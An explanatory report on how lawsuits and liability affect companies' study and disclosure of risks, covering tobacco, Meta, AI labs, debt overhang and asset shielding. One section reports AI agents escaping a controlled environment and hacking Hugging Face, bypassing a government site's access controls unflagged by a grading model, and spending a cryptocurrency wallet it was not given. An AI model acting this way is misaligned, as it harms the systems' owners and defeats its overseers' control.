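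Strict liability would do more to preserve a company's incentive to study its risks, because the company would owe the same compensation whether or not it knew about them. Shavell showed in 1992 that a company under strict liability has the right incentive to find out about its risks.

A lab may also learn about a flaw without testing, for example when an engineer stumbles on it. It can then make the $2 billion repair, or hide what it knows and hope to owe only $1 billion. With these numbers, hiding is cheaper if the chance that the record comes out is below one in three. Legal discovery therefore makes a lab more likely to repair the flaws it knows about, but less willing to look for others.

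The example leaves out some good reasons to test. Customers want to know whether a model works, and a test that finds a danger often finds a defect that would have reduced sales anyway. A record of careful testing can also help a company in court if it acted on the results, but careful analysis can hurt its case if it didn't. In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi described car-defect cases to adults eligible for jury service. Participants wanted higher punitive damages when the company had weighed the cost of a repair against the deaths it would prevent, although economists would want the company to do this.

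### How lawyers steered tobacco research

Cigarette makers are the best-documented example, because lawsuits forced them to release tens of millions of pages of internal documents. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, most of the large American companies promised, in a statement published in more than 400 newspapers, to support research into tobacco and health. The body they set up to fund this research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

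The council had a scientific director, but the companies' lawyers chose some of the projects. At a 1981 meeting of the companies' general counsel, according to notes that later came out in court, someone explained that a project the director disliked could become a "lawyers' special project". The aim was to protect the work by putting it under the lawyers, because "we did not want it out in the open".

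Individual companies took similar precautions. Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Cologne in the early 1970s, after an executive recommended it as a place to do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country". In a handwritten note, Thomas Osdene, one of the company's research directors, called for documents to stay in Cologne and said he would act on important letters sent to his home and then destroy them. In 1985, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed that staff remove biological studies from the files as "deadwood" and ship them to England without making any notes about it.

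In the clearest cases, lawyers objected to the research because of lawsuits. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a sign that it might be addictive. A law firm that worked for the industry warned that doing and publishing such research was "ill-advised from a litigation point of view". Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and it closed his laboratory in 1984.

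Chemists at Liggett, a smaller company, added palladium and another compound to tobacco. Led by James Mold, they found that tar from the treated cigarettes caused far fewer tumors when painted on the skin of mice. Liggett could have sold the new cigarette by the late 1970s, but it never did. Mold testified in a smoker's lawsuit that lawyers attended the project's meetings, collected the notes and tried to stop the work. The lawyers worried that advertising one cigarette as safer would suggest that all the others were dangerous. Liggett gave other reasons, including doubt about whether results in mice applied to people. The device makers that Galasso and Luo studied had a similar worry, that a redesign would count as evidence against the old product.

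In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled after a long trial that the leading cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades. She found that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" and had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, checked their papers, and relied on baseless claims of privilege. An earlier appeals ruling prevented her from making the companies give up their profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections instead, the first of which appeared in newspapers in November 2017.

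The tobacco case fits the testing example closely, since the only complete repair was to stop selling cigarettes. Concealment also worked for a long time. No smoker collected damages from an American cigarette company until 2001, 47 years after the first suit, although by then the industry had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion. But the companies would probably have hidden some of their research even if nobody could sue them, because honest research would also have frightened customers and invited regulation.

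### Meta's research on young users

Meta has faced similar accusations. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, released thousands of its internal documents to the press and regulators. Researchers had written on one slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company changed its rules for sensitive research about six weeks after the leak. They said it suggested that researchers could either involve lawyers, so that privilege would cover their work, or describe their findings vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Two former researchers testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that lawyers had restricted studies of children who used Meta's virtual reality products. Meta said the claims rested on a few examples combined to fit a false story. It also said it had approved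 nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety.

The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' messages. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine conversations between lawyers and clients and that nobody had deleted any findings.

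Plaintiffs also point to a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. One employee compared this to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were bad and kept that information to themselves. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. This is plausible, since people who knew they were giving up Facebook may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have fixed the flaw by running a better study.

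These disputes went to trial in August 2026. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* describes the trial's central question as whether Meta hid or downplayed its platforms' effects on minors. Days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

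Meta also agreed to change its products. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them "likes". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said these changes mattered much more than the money. Meta still faces other suits over harm to young users, and lawyers told The Information that the deal probably won't help it in those cases (*Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

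Managers elsewhere could conclude from the settlement that hiding a danger is expensive, or that Meta would have been safer if it had never surveyed teenage girls, because there would have been no slide to leak. The timing in the employees' account suggests that fear of another leak, rather than any one lawsuit, led Meta to change its research rules. But fear of leaks is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits, since leaked documents soon end up in complaints.

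### What AI labs have stopped publishing

AI companies publish less than they used to about how they build their models. Their average transparency score from a Stanford-led group of researchers fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025, although the researchers changed their questions and some of the companies in between. IBM scored 95 and is subject to the same copyright law as the others, so legal risk doesn't force a company to be secretive.

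The kind of information a lab withholds can suggest whether it is more concerned about rivals or lawsuits. A rival can copy a training method, but evidence that a chatbot upset some of its users is far more useful to plaintiffs than to rivals. If lawsuits were the main cause of secrecy, labs would hide evidence of harm before technical details.

Much of what labs have withheld appears to be technical detail. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay important papers on generative AI by six months to protect its lead. In March 2023, three months before authors first sued it, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training method and data. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

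Details about training data can help both rivals and plaintiffs. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper as evidence. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have been protecting a commercial secret, since rivals could copy its choice of data, but that explanation is weaker here than for GPT-4 because Meta let almost anyone download the model itself.

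xAI gave a commercial reason when it sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The same summaries would help copyright owners decide whom to sue, so a company can honestly give one reason and benefit from the other.

A dispute over deleted files shows how a court can reject a company's claim of privilege. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two collections of books that it had downloaded from a pirate library. It first told a court that it deleted them because it no longer used them, and later argued that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, partly because it had kept changing its position. OpenAI said it would appeal. It deleted the files before authors sued,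 but a company can anticipate a lawsuit long before one is filed.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that AI companies held important information about their systems' dangers and had little obligation to share it. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice shortly before the letter, after the press reported on it.

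Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for a firm to avoid studying its risks or publishing the results. Wired reported in December 2025 that economists had left OpenAI, partly because they thought it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had widened its economic research. A worker who loses a job to AI has no obvious claim against the AI's developer, so fear of damages cannot explain much of any such reluctance. Fear of regulation or bad publicity is a more likely cause.

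### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

OpenAI's behavior after the Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the argument that lawsuits cause secrecy. On 3 August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI's Sam Altman to keep evidence about an agent that had escaped its controlled environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They wanted every record, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

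Several states were already investigating OpenAI over its chatbot and had issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, in June. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covered user engagement, minors and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with people. A lawyer advising OpenAI that summer could easily have told it to write down as little as possible about other incidents.

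Instead, the company created a public page for them. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), it released six reports in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. It added four more in mid-October, the same week eight states sued it, bringing the total to 19.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the behavior. In another test, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and used the money to finish its task, on the grounds that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. Either record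 would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

Most of the 19 incidents date from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. It learned of three of the four October cases only in August or September. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all of the traffic from its training and evaluation runs, and this more thorough search probably turned up the old incidents. That would be an innocent explanation for the delay, and it counts against the idea that legal threats make companies stop looking. The most recent incident took place on 6 October and was on the page within ten days.

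OpenAI had several reasons to publish. The states had already told it to preserve evidence about one breach, and lawsuits could expose the rest. The owners of the websites had their own logs and might have revealed an intrusion first. The chance of exposure was well above the one in three from the testing example, so OpenAI could expect to lose more by hiding the incidents than by publishing them. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026), and investors would have punished the company for a scandal that emerged just after the sale.

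OpenAI may also have risked little by publishing the reports. Downloading hospital statistics does little measurable damage, so admitting it creates little legal liability. OpenAI could also describe a remedy, since it had blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. Based on the testing example, we would expect a lab to be open about this kind of incident. We would learn more if OpenAI reported a flaw that had caused a billion dollars of damage and that it could fix only by withdrawing its best model. No outsider can check whether the 19 cases include the worst ones, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

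OpenAI has also published figures that help people suing over its chatbot. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Plaintiffs can cite the figure to show that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people relied on ChatGPT, though the company can use the same study to show that it was trying to help them.

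### Courts, safety laws and whistleblowers

Discovery has probably revealed more about corporate risk research than any voluntary disclosure. In Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry, a judge ordered the release of about 39,000 documents in 1998 after rejecting the companies' claims of privilege. Discovery in the Anthropic copyright case also exposed messages between the company's staff. Some people who doubt that damages will make labs safer still favor liability because they think a lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to get the servers and messages that show what went wrong after a serious accident.

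But legal discovery can reveal only what someone recorded, and it usually comes years late. Disclosure laws can work faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and they can owe penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

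The act requires developers to report only some safety incidents. They must report loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. They must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably have kept the hospital-data incident from the state without breaking this rule. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a lab with poor monitoring has less to report than a lab with good monitoring.

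The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because it requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. A company that skips the evaluation breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. This resembles the last row of the table, except that the penalty doesn't depend on a victim proving what the company should have tested.

Whistleblower laws raise the chance that hidden knowledge comes out. California's act forbids large developers to punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Federal securities law also pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. A lab with thousands of employees therefore can't rely on all of them to keep a dangerous secret. But a company that worries about informants may withhold test results from more of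 its employees, including engineers who could have fixed the flaw.

### What a lab must tell its shareholders

Securities law penalizes silence more directly once a company sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or omitted a required one, and an honest mistake is generally no defense for the company. Not knowing about a risk, which was worth $3 billion to the lab in the testing example, is therefore worth much less to a company whose prospectus turns out to be wrong.

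If Anthropic wrongly left a danger out of its prospectus and that danger pushed the share price 20 percent below the offer price, buyers of the $91.6 billion in shares could claim about $18 billion, as much as Meta agreed to pay the states.

Fear of regulators can encourage a company to hide a risk, and shareholders can then sue it for doing so. In 2018, engineers at Google discovered that a flaw in the Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept quiet for months and told investors that its risks had not changed in any important way. Its share price fell when the press revealed the flaw, shareholders sued, and the company settled for $350 million in 2024.

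Anthropic's prospectus shows the effect of this pressure. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Besides catastrophic accidents, Anthropic warns that its models do a growing share of its safety research and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Nolan also reports an admission that few companies would volunteer: models have become better at hiding their aims, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

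Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. It says its views on safety could bring "political backlash" as well, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Product liability therefore gives the company a reason to say less about a danger, even though securities law gives it a reason to say more.

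The length of the warnings is weak evidence of openness. Companies going public commonly list many risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They do this partly to protect themselves, because an investor who read a warning will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. A general warning about rogue models gives that protection without revealing how often a model misbehaved in recent tests. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly, so that Anthropic sounds more like a normal company.

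Nobody verifies that the list of risks is complete before the shares go on sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Enforcement comes mostly from lawsuits after the share price has fallen, and those protect shareholders. A danger that would hurt the public without hurting the share price may not belong in a prospectus. For example, Chakravorti found only one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and nothing about workers losing their skills.

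### Making safety records less dangerous to keep

Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about costs that fall on everyone else. It would explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it serves the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

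Kierans and colleagues want labs to record how they investigate risks and why they accept some of them. They draw on research on Japan's nuclear industry that found companies and officials practiced "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The plant had followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. A lab could likewise complete every test on a checklist without ever asking about the danger its engineers worry about most.

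They also argue that good records reduce a company's liability, so labs should want to keep them. Their main evidence is a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said thorough documentation could help an operator show it had taken due care. This is reasonable to expect of a company that acts on what it finds. But in the testing example, a record of a $2 billion flaw that the lab chose not to repair raises the damages from $1 billion to $4 billion. Voluntary documentation therefore appeals most to companies that have little to hide or can afford the repairs.

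A law could reduce this penalty by keeping some safety reports out of court. After the EPA cut its penalties, it received 11,000 overdue reports, which suggests that many firms will disclose a danger if doing so costs them less. Congress took a related approach in 2005, when it made hospitals' reports to specialist safety organizations privileged so that staff could discuss mistakes more freely.

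Such a privilege could lead AI labs to do more testing, but it could also hide evidence that victims need. A law that protected any study labeled as safety research would have helped tobacco lawyers keep damaging studies out of court. The hospital law limits this danger by protecting the report and leaving the original medical records open to discovery. A similar rule for labs could protect an engineer's analysis of an accident while letting victims see the model's logs, the test results and when managers learned of the flaw.

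## How firms invest when a lawsuit could bankrupt them

Merck's Vioxx settlement equaled a fifth of one year's sales, and Meta's settlement with the states equaled about 9 percent, so both companies could pay and stay in business. But when lawsuits might cost a firm more than everything it owns, its owners may refuse to fund safety measures that are clearly worth the money, because the benefit would go to the people suing them. They may also take gambles they would normally reject. Many firms in this position have instead bought steadier businesses or moved money out of plaintiffs' reach.

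### A firm that owes more than it owns

Suppose a firm has assets of 10 and has lost lawsuits that will cost it 12, though the money is not due for some years. If nothing changes, the plaintiffs will eventually take all 10 and the owners will get nothing.

The firm could spend 1 on a safety measure that returns 1.5, for example by preventing recalls. This would raise its assets from 10 to 10.5, but the plaintiffs would take all of it, so the owners would gain nothing. If the owners had to pay for the measure with their own money, they would lose 1.

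The firm could also take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of adding 10 to its assets and a 90 percent chance of losing 2. The gamble loses 0.8 on average. But if it succeeds, the firm has 20, pays the plaintiffs in full and has 8 left for the owners. That 10 percent chance of 8 is worth 0.8 to the owners, who would otherwise get nothing. The table shows each side's expected payoff.

| | Owners | Plaintiffs | Total |
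| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety measure | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Gamble | 0.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Refusing the safety measure is an example of debt overhang. Myers (1976) showed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* that a firm run for its shareholders will turn down worthwhile investments when creditors would collect too much of the return. The firm in the example is 2 short of what it owes, so the first 2 of any return would go to creditors, and the owners would put in 1 only if the safety measure returned more than 3.

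The problem arises when the debt falls due after the investment opportunity has passed. If it falls due before the firm has to decide, the creditors can take over and make the investment themselves. Lawsuits often have the first kind of timing, since plaintiffs may wait years for a verdict and can't run the company in the meantime. Myers applied the argument to maintenance, research and staff training as well as new factories, because a firm can choose how much to spend on each. The argument also covers safety testing, since that spending is a choice too.

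Creditors can't easily solve this with a contract, because managers can always claim that a project is worth less than it is. A settlement may work better. If the plaintiffs accept 10.3 instead of 12, the owners can put in 1 for the safety measure, pay the 10.3 and keep 1.2. Both sides then do better than if the firm had done nothing. A deal like this is much harder to reach with thousands of plaintiffs who have separate lawyers and can each hold out for more.

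Taking this gamble is called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. They argue that this is why nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. A bank can protect itself by refusing to lend or by charging more interest, but someone injured by a company's product usually had no chance to refuse the risk or charge for it.

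Most firms that face a ruinous lawsuit haven't lost it yet, and their owners will want to gamble only if the suit is likely to succeed as well as very large. Suppose the firm will owe 12 if it loses and nothing if it wins. The gamble then gains the owners 0.8 if the firm loses and costs them 0.8 if it wins, so they take it only if they think defeat is more likely than not. If the chance of defeat were below one in three, they would pay for the safety measure with their own money.

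A firm with assets of 10 that already owes 12 is judgment-proof, so its owners lose nothing if another accident adds 6 to its debts. The new victims share the 10 with the earlier victims, whose recovery falls from 10 to 6.7.

### How firms grew after learning of a new danger

Real firms facing a new legal danger often responded by growing instead. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) studied American companies whose workers had been handling a chemical that the government later added to its list of carcinogens. Employers must compensate workers whose jobs make them ill, even if nobody was careless, and can owe much more if they knew of the danger and took few precautions. Asbestos, the worst precedent, had bankrupted at least 85 firms.

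A new listing is useful to researchers because it raises what a firm may have to pay later but hardly affects its current cash, since cancers take years to appear and lawsuits follow later still. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) reports that the 2011 study put the typical potential liability at around 5 percent of a firm's assets. That was enough to make financial distress about 30 times as likely at the median exposed firm.

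The study's March 2010 draft covers 121 newly listed chemicals and 2,209 exposed firms. Gormley and Matsa identified these firms with a government survey from the early 1980s, in which inspectors recorded the substances that workers encountered at 4,490 workplaces. They counted a firm as exposed if at least 7.5 percent of the workers in its industry had been in contact with the chemical. They compared exposed firms with unexposed ones in related industries over the ten years before and after each listing.

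The exposed firms' assets grew about 10 percent more than the comparison firms'. The extra growth began in the year of the listing and lasted two or three years. Sales rose by a similar amount, so the firms were not just buying equipment to protect their workers.

Firms in poor financial health grew the most. Among the quarter of firms closest to bankruptcy, the exposed ones increased their assets by 38 percent and their sales by 48 percent relative to similar unexposed firms. The quarter with the lowest bankruptcy risk showed no extra growth.

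About half of the additional assets came from buying other companies. The exposed firms looked for large businesses that generated a lot of cash, many of them in unrelated industries, and paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than other buyers did. They financed their growth mostly with money from shareholders and did not significantly increase their debt. Investors disliked the purchases, and exposed buyers' shares did 1.3 percentage points worse than other buyers' shares in the three days around an announcement.

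Cigarette makers had done much the same. After the US Surgeon General's report on smoking in 1964, they expanded into dog food, whisky and oil. In the 1980s, when research on second-hand smoke brought new legal trouble, R.J. Reynolds bought Nabisco, and Philip Morris bought General Foods and later Kraft.

### Why growing to survive differs from gambling

This kind of growth is close to the opposite of risk-shifting. Suppose the firm with assets of 10 has not lost its case yet, and it sells new shares for 5 to buy a business worth only 4.5. If it then loses the case, it has 14.5, pays the full 12 and survives with 2.5. The plaintiffs receive 2 more than they would have without the purchase, while the shareholders, old and new together, are 2.5 worse off. Even if the firm wins, the shareholders lose the 0.5 that it overpaid. A lawyer told Gormley and Matsa that, similarly, if you win the lottery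 while someone you hit with your car is suing you, the victim benefits.

Managers have more reason than shareholders to want such a purchase. Bankruptcy can cost managers their jobs, their reputations and much of their wealth, while most shareholders also own stakes in many other companies. Exposed firms whose rules made it hard for shareholders to challenge managers grew by about 34 percent. Those with strong shareholder rights didn't grow and instead paid out more cash to shareholders. Growth was also higher where senior managers owned a large stake and large institutional investors owned little.

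The exposed firms that grew fastest were 16 percentage points less likely than the slowest to lose their chief executive or disappear from the data within five years. Healthier firms may have found it easier to grow, so this comparison is weaker than the others. Some of the growth may also have helped shareholders, because a firm in financial trouble loses skilled staff and can't fund good projects. Gormley and Matsa say only that managers' concern about their own risk may have played a part in the 2010 draft, but they call it the primary motive in the abstract of the published article.

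*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) supports this with evidence from US states that passed laws protecting managers from hostile takeovers. Nobody had sued these firms over a new danger, but the laws gave their managers more freedom to do as they liked. The firms held more cash, took less risk and made over a quarter more acquisitions outside their main business. They too bought cash cows, and their share prices fell when they announced the deals.

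How a firm pays its managers also affects how it invests. A stock option is worth a lot if the share price soars, but its holder loses no more if the price collapses than if it slips. Gormley and colleagues found that managers with more of this one-sided pay were less likely to buy unrelated businesses after a carcinogen listing, and that they cut research less. The average exposed firm reduced its research spending only slightly, if at all.

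Firms also weigh their chances of survival when they decide whether to insure. The price of product liability insurance rose suddenly in 1985. Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, followed 115 firms that had bought it before then, of which 55 kept it and 60 dropped it. Large firms and firms without debt were more likely to drop it, since they could absorb a loss. Firms with very high debts were too, probably because their owners had little left to protect. Five years later, the firms without insurance had generally reduced their overall risk more than the insured firms had, so dropping insurance is not necessarily reckless.

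### What happens to precautions

Studies of pollution give a better idea of what happens to safety. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills during and after years of low cash flow. Spills did not predict later cash flow, which suggests that the shortage of money came first. Two natural experiments, in which outside events changed how much money firms had, had similar results. Debt overhang predicts this pattern, but it may also arise simply because firms without cash can't pay for maintenance.

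A change in the law provides a cleaner test of what owners do when they have less to lose. A company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Bestfoods that a parent is liable as the operator of a bankrupt subsidiary's polluted site only if it ran the site itself. Some lower courts had made parents pay if they merely had the power to control the subsidiary.

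Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants where the rule had already been narrow. Over the next five years, toxic emissions at the newly protected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. These plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it, making 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes while their output and employment hardly changed. The effect came mostly from subsidiaries short of money and from parents that were close to financial distress or already owed money for environmental damage.

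This seems to conflict with the study of carcinogens, in which firms near bankruptcy tried to become safer investments. One likely reason for the difference is that managers may lose their jobs if their whole company fails, whereas a parent company's managers can keep theirs when one subsidiary fails, so they can take more risks with it. The carcinogen study also has little evidence on precautions, so a firm could have bought a steady food business while neglecting its old factories.

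Many companies organize themselves with these rules in mind. In *Managing risk in corporate groups*, Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023) used data on 931,018 groups of companies in sixteen countries and scored each country on how readily its courts make one member of a group pay another's debts. Groups of the same size have about 16 percent fewer subsidiaries in Germany, where courts do this most readily, than in Britain, where they do it least readily. Groups in countries where courts do this less readily also invest more and grow faster, but their revenue is more likely to collapse. Belenzon and colleagues stress that these are mostly correlations, and countries differ in many other ways.

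Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study of the chemical industry in which one extra layer of companies within a group was associated with a 39 percent increase in toxic emissions. However, companies that plan to pollute may be more likely to add layers, so the layers may not have caused the whole increase.

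### Purdue's withdrawals and Johnson & Johnson's talc company

Owners can also take money out of a firm before plaintiffs can reach it. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. According to a 2024 Supreme Court opinion, the family took less than 15 percent of Purdue's yearly revenue before the plea and as much as 70 percent afterwards. Between 2008 and 2016 it withdrew about $11 billion, which reduced the company's assets by three-quarters. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

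The Sackler family has said that more than half of the money it withdrew from Purdue went to taxes or into businesses that it planned to sell to help pay for a settlement. Even so, the withdrawals fit the theory of debt overhang. Any money left in Purdue might have gone to the plaintiffs, so the owners had little reason to invest it there. Shareholders of the well-governed firms in the carcinogen study also received more cash, but those firms could still pay their debts.

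American courts can recover such withdrawals if the company was insolvent at the time or its owners meant to cheat its creditors, but proving this takes years. The Sacklers offered up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from further lawsuits, but the Supreme Court rejected the deal in 2024. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan under which they will pay up to $7 billion over fifteen years.

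Johnson & Johnson tried to protect its assets from lawsuits even though it was worth more than $400 billion and was not close to bankruptcy. About 38,000 people had sued the company, claiming that its talc powder gave them cancer, which it denies. In October 2021 it used a Texas law to split its consumer business in two and put the talc claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. The filing paused the lawsuits and might have let Johnson & Johnson settle all of them at once.

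The plan failed because Johnson & Johnson had guaranteed LTL funding of up to about $61.5 billion, a promise meant to make the plan fair. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a company with this much money behind it was not in financial distress and did not belong in bankruptcy. Judges rejected two more attempts, the last in March 2025, and Johnson & Johnson returned to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts. It spent around $15 billion a year on research during this period. The prospect of a cheaper and quicker settlement was reason enough for the company to try to shield its assets, even without a fear of ruin.

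### How the tobacco settlement turned a debt into a charge on sales

The cigarette companies avoided bankruptcy in a different way. In November 1998 the four largest agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that for as long as they sold cigarettes. The states had sued to recover what they had already spent treating smokers, but the amount each company pays depends on how many cigarettes it sells now.

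The agreement sets a base payment for each year, which eventually reaches $9 billion. Each company pays a share based on its current sales. The total rises with inflation and falls when the companies together sell less than they did in 1997. Because 98 percent of the payment moves in line with sales, the payment falls by 49 percent before inflation if sales drop to half the 1997 level.

This works much like a tax. In 1997 the companies sold about 24 billion packs, so $9 billion comes to roughly 38 cents a pack. When they signed the agreement, the largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for most of the settlement. The companies could pass on the cost because many smokers can't easily quit and because their main competitors were paying the same charge. To keep small manufacturers from undercutting the companies that signed, the states passed laws requiring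 those outside the agreement to set aside a similar amount for each cigarette.

The arrangement also gave the states an interest in cigarette sales. Some sold bonds that they planned to repay with the companies' payments. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that posting the bond might make it miss its next payment to the states, of about $2.6 billion. More than thirty state attorneys general, many from offices that had been suing the company only a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the appeal bond. The judge nearly halved it.

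A payment linked to sales has an advantage over a fixed debt because it shrinks when the firm does. In the earlier example, suppose the plaintiffs trade their claim to 12 for 90 percent of whatever the firm turns out to be worth. If the firm spends 1 of its own money on the safety measure, its value rises from 10 to 10.5, and the owners gain 0.05. If it gambles, they now lose 0.08 on average. These incentives are weak, but they favor the safety measure over the gamble. The plaintiffs can expect 9.45 if the firm takes the safety measure, compared with 8.4 if they keep the fixed debt and the firm gambles.

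A charge on sales doesn't reward a safer product, because tobacco companies pay the same amount per pack however harmful the cigarettes are. The agreement restricted their advertising, and higher prices led some people to smoke less, but neither gave the companies a reason to do safety research.

An AI lab could agree to a similar deal, for example by paying the states 5 percent of its revenue. If OpenAI reached its projected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, the states would receive $5.25 billion that year, so they would lose money if a court made the company delay a model. The lab would find it harder than the cigarette companies did to pass the cost on to its customers, because they could switch to a rival that had not settled.

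### Why growth at AI labs is weak evidence

Frontier labs somewhat resemble the firms in the carcinogen study, since they have grown very quickly and raised most of their money by selling shares. But they were doing this before anyone sued them over their models. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, five months before authors first sued OpenAI. Anthropic also raised large sums while authors were suing it, but a lab needs money for computing power with or without a lawsuit. Every large lab faces claims of some kind, so there are no similar labs without lawsuits to compare them with.

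If labs were growing to survive their lawsuits, we would expect the weakest ones to grow faster soon after a major suit and to overpay for steady, unrelated businesses. OpenAI's purchase of the hardware start-up io in 2025, for about $6.5 billion in shares, doesn't fit because io had no product on sale. The closest match may be SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, which combined a lab that was spending heavily with a rocket and satellite business that had large revenues. But Elon Musk controlled both companies and wanted to put data centers in orbit, and xAI would have needed the cash even if nobody had sued it.

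Risk-shifting is also hard to establish, because competition with rivals already gives a lab a reason to release a model too early. At valuations above $1 trillion, the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic have a great deal to lose, unlike the owners in the example. This could change quickly if investors lost confidence and a lab became unable to pay a court judgment.

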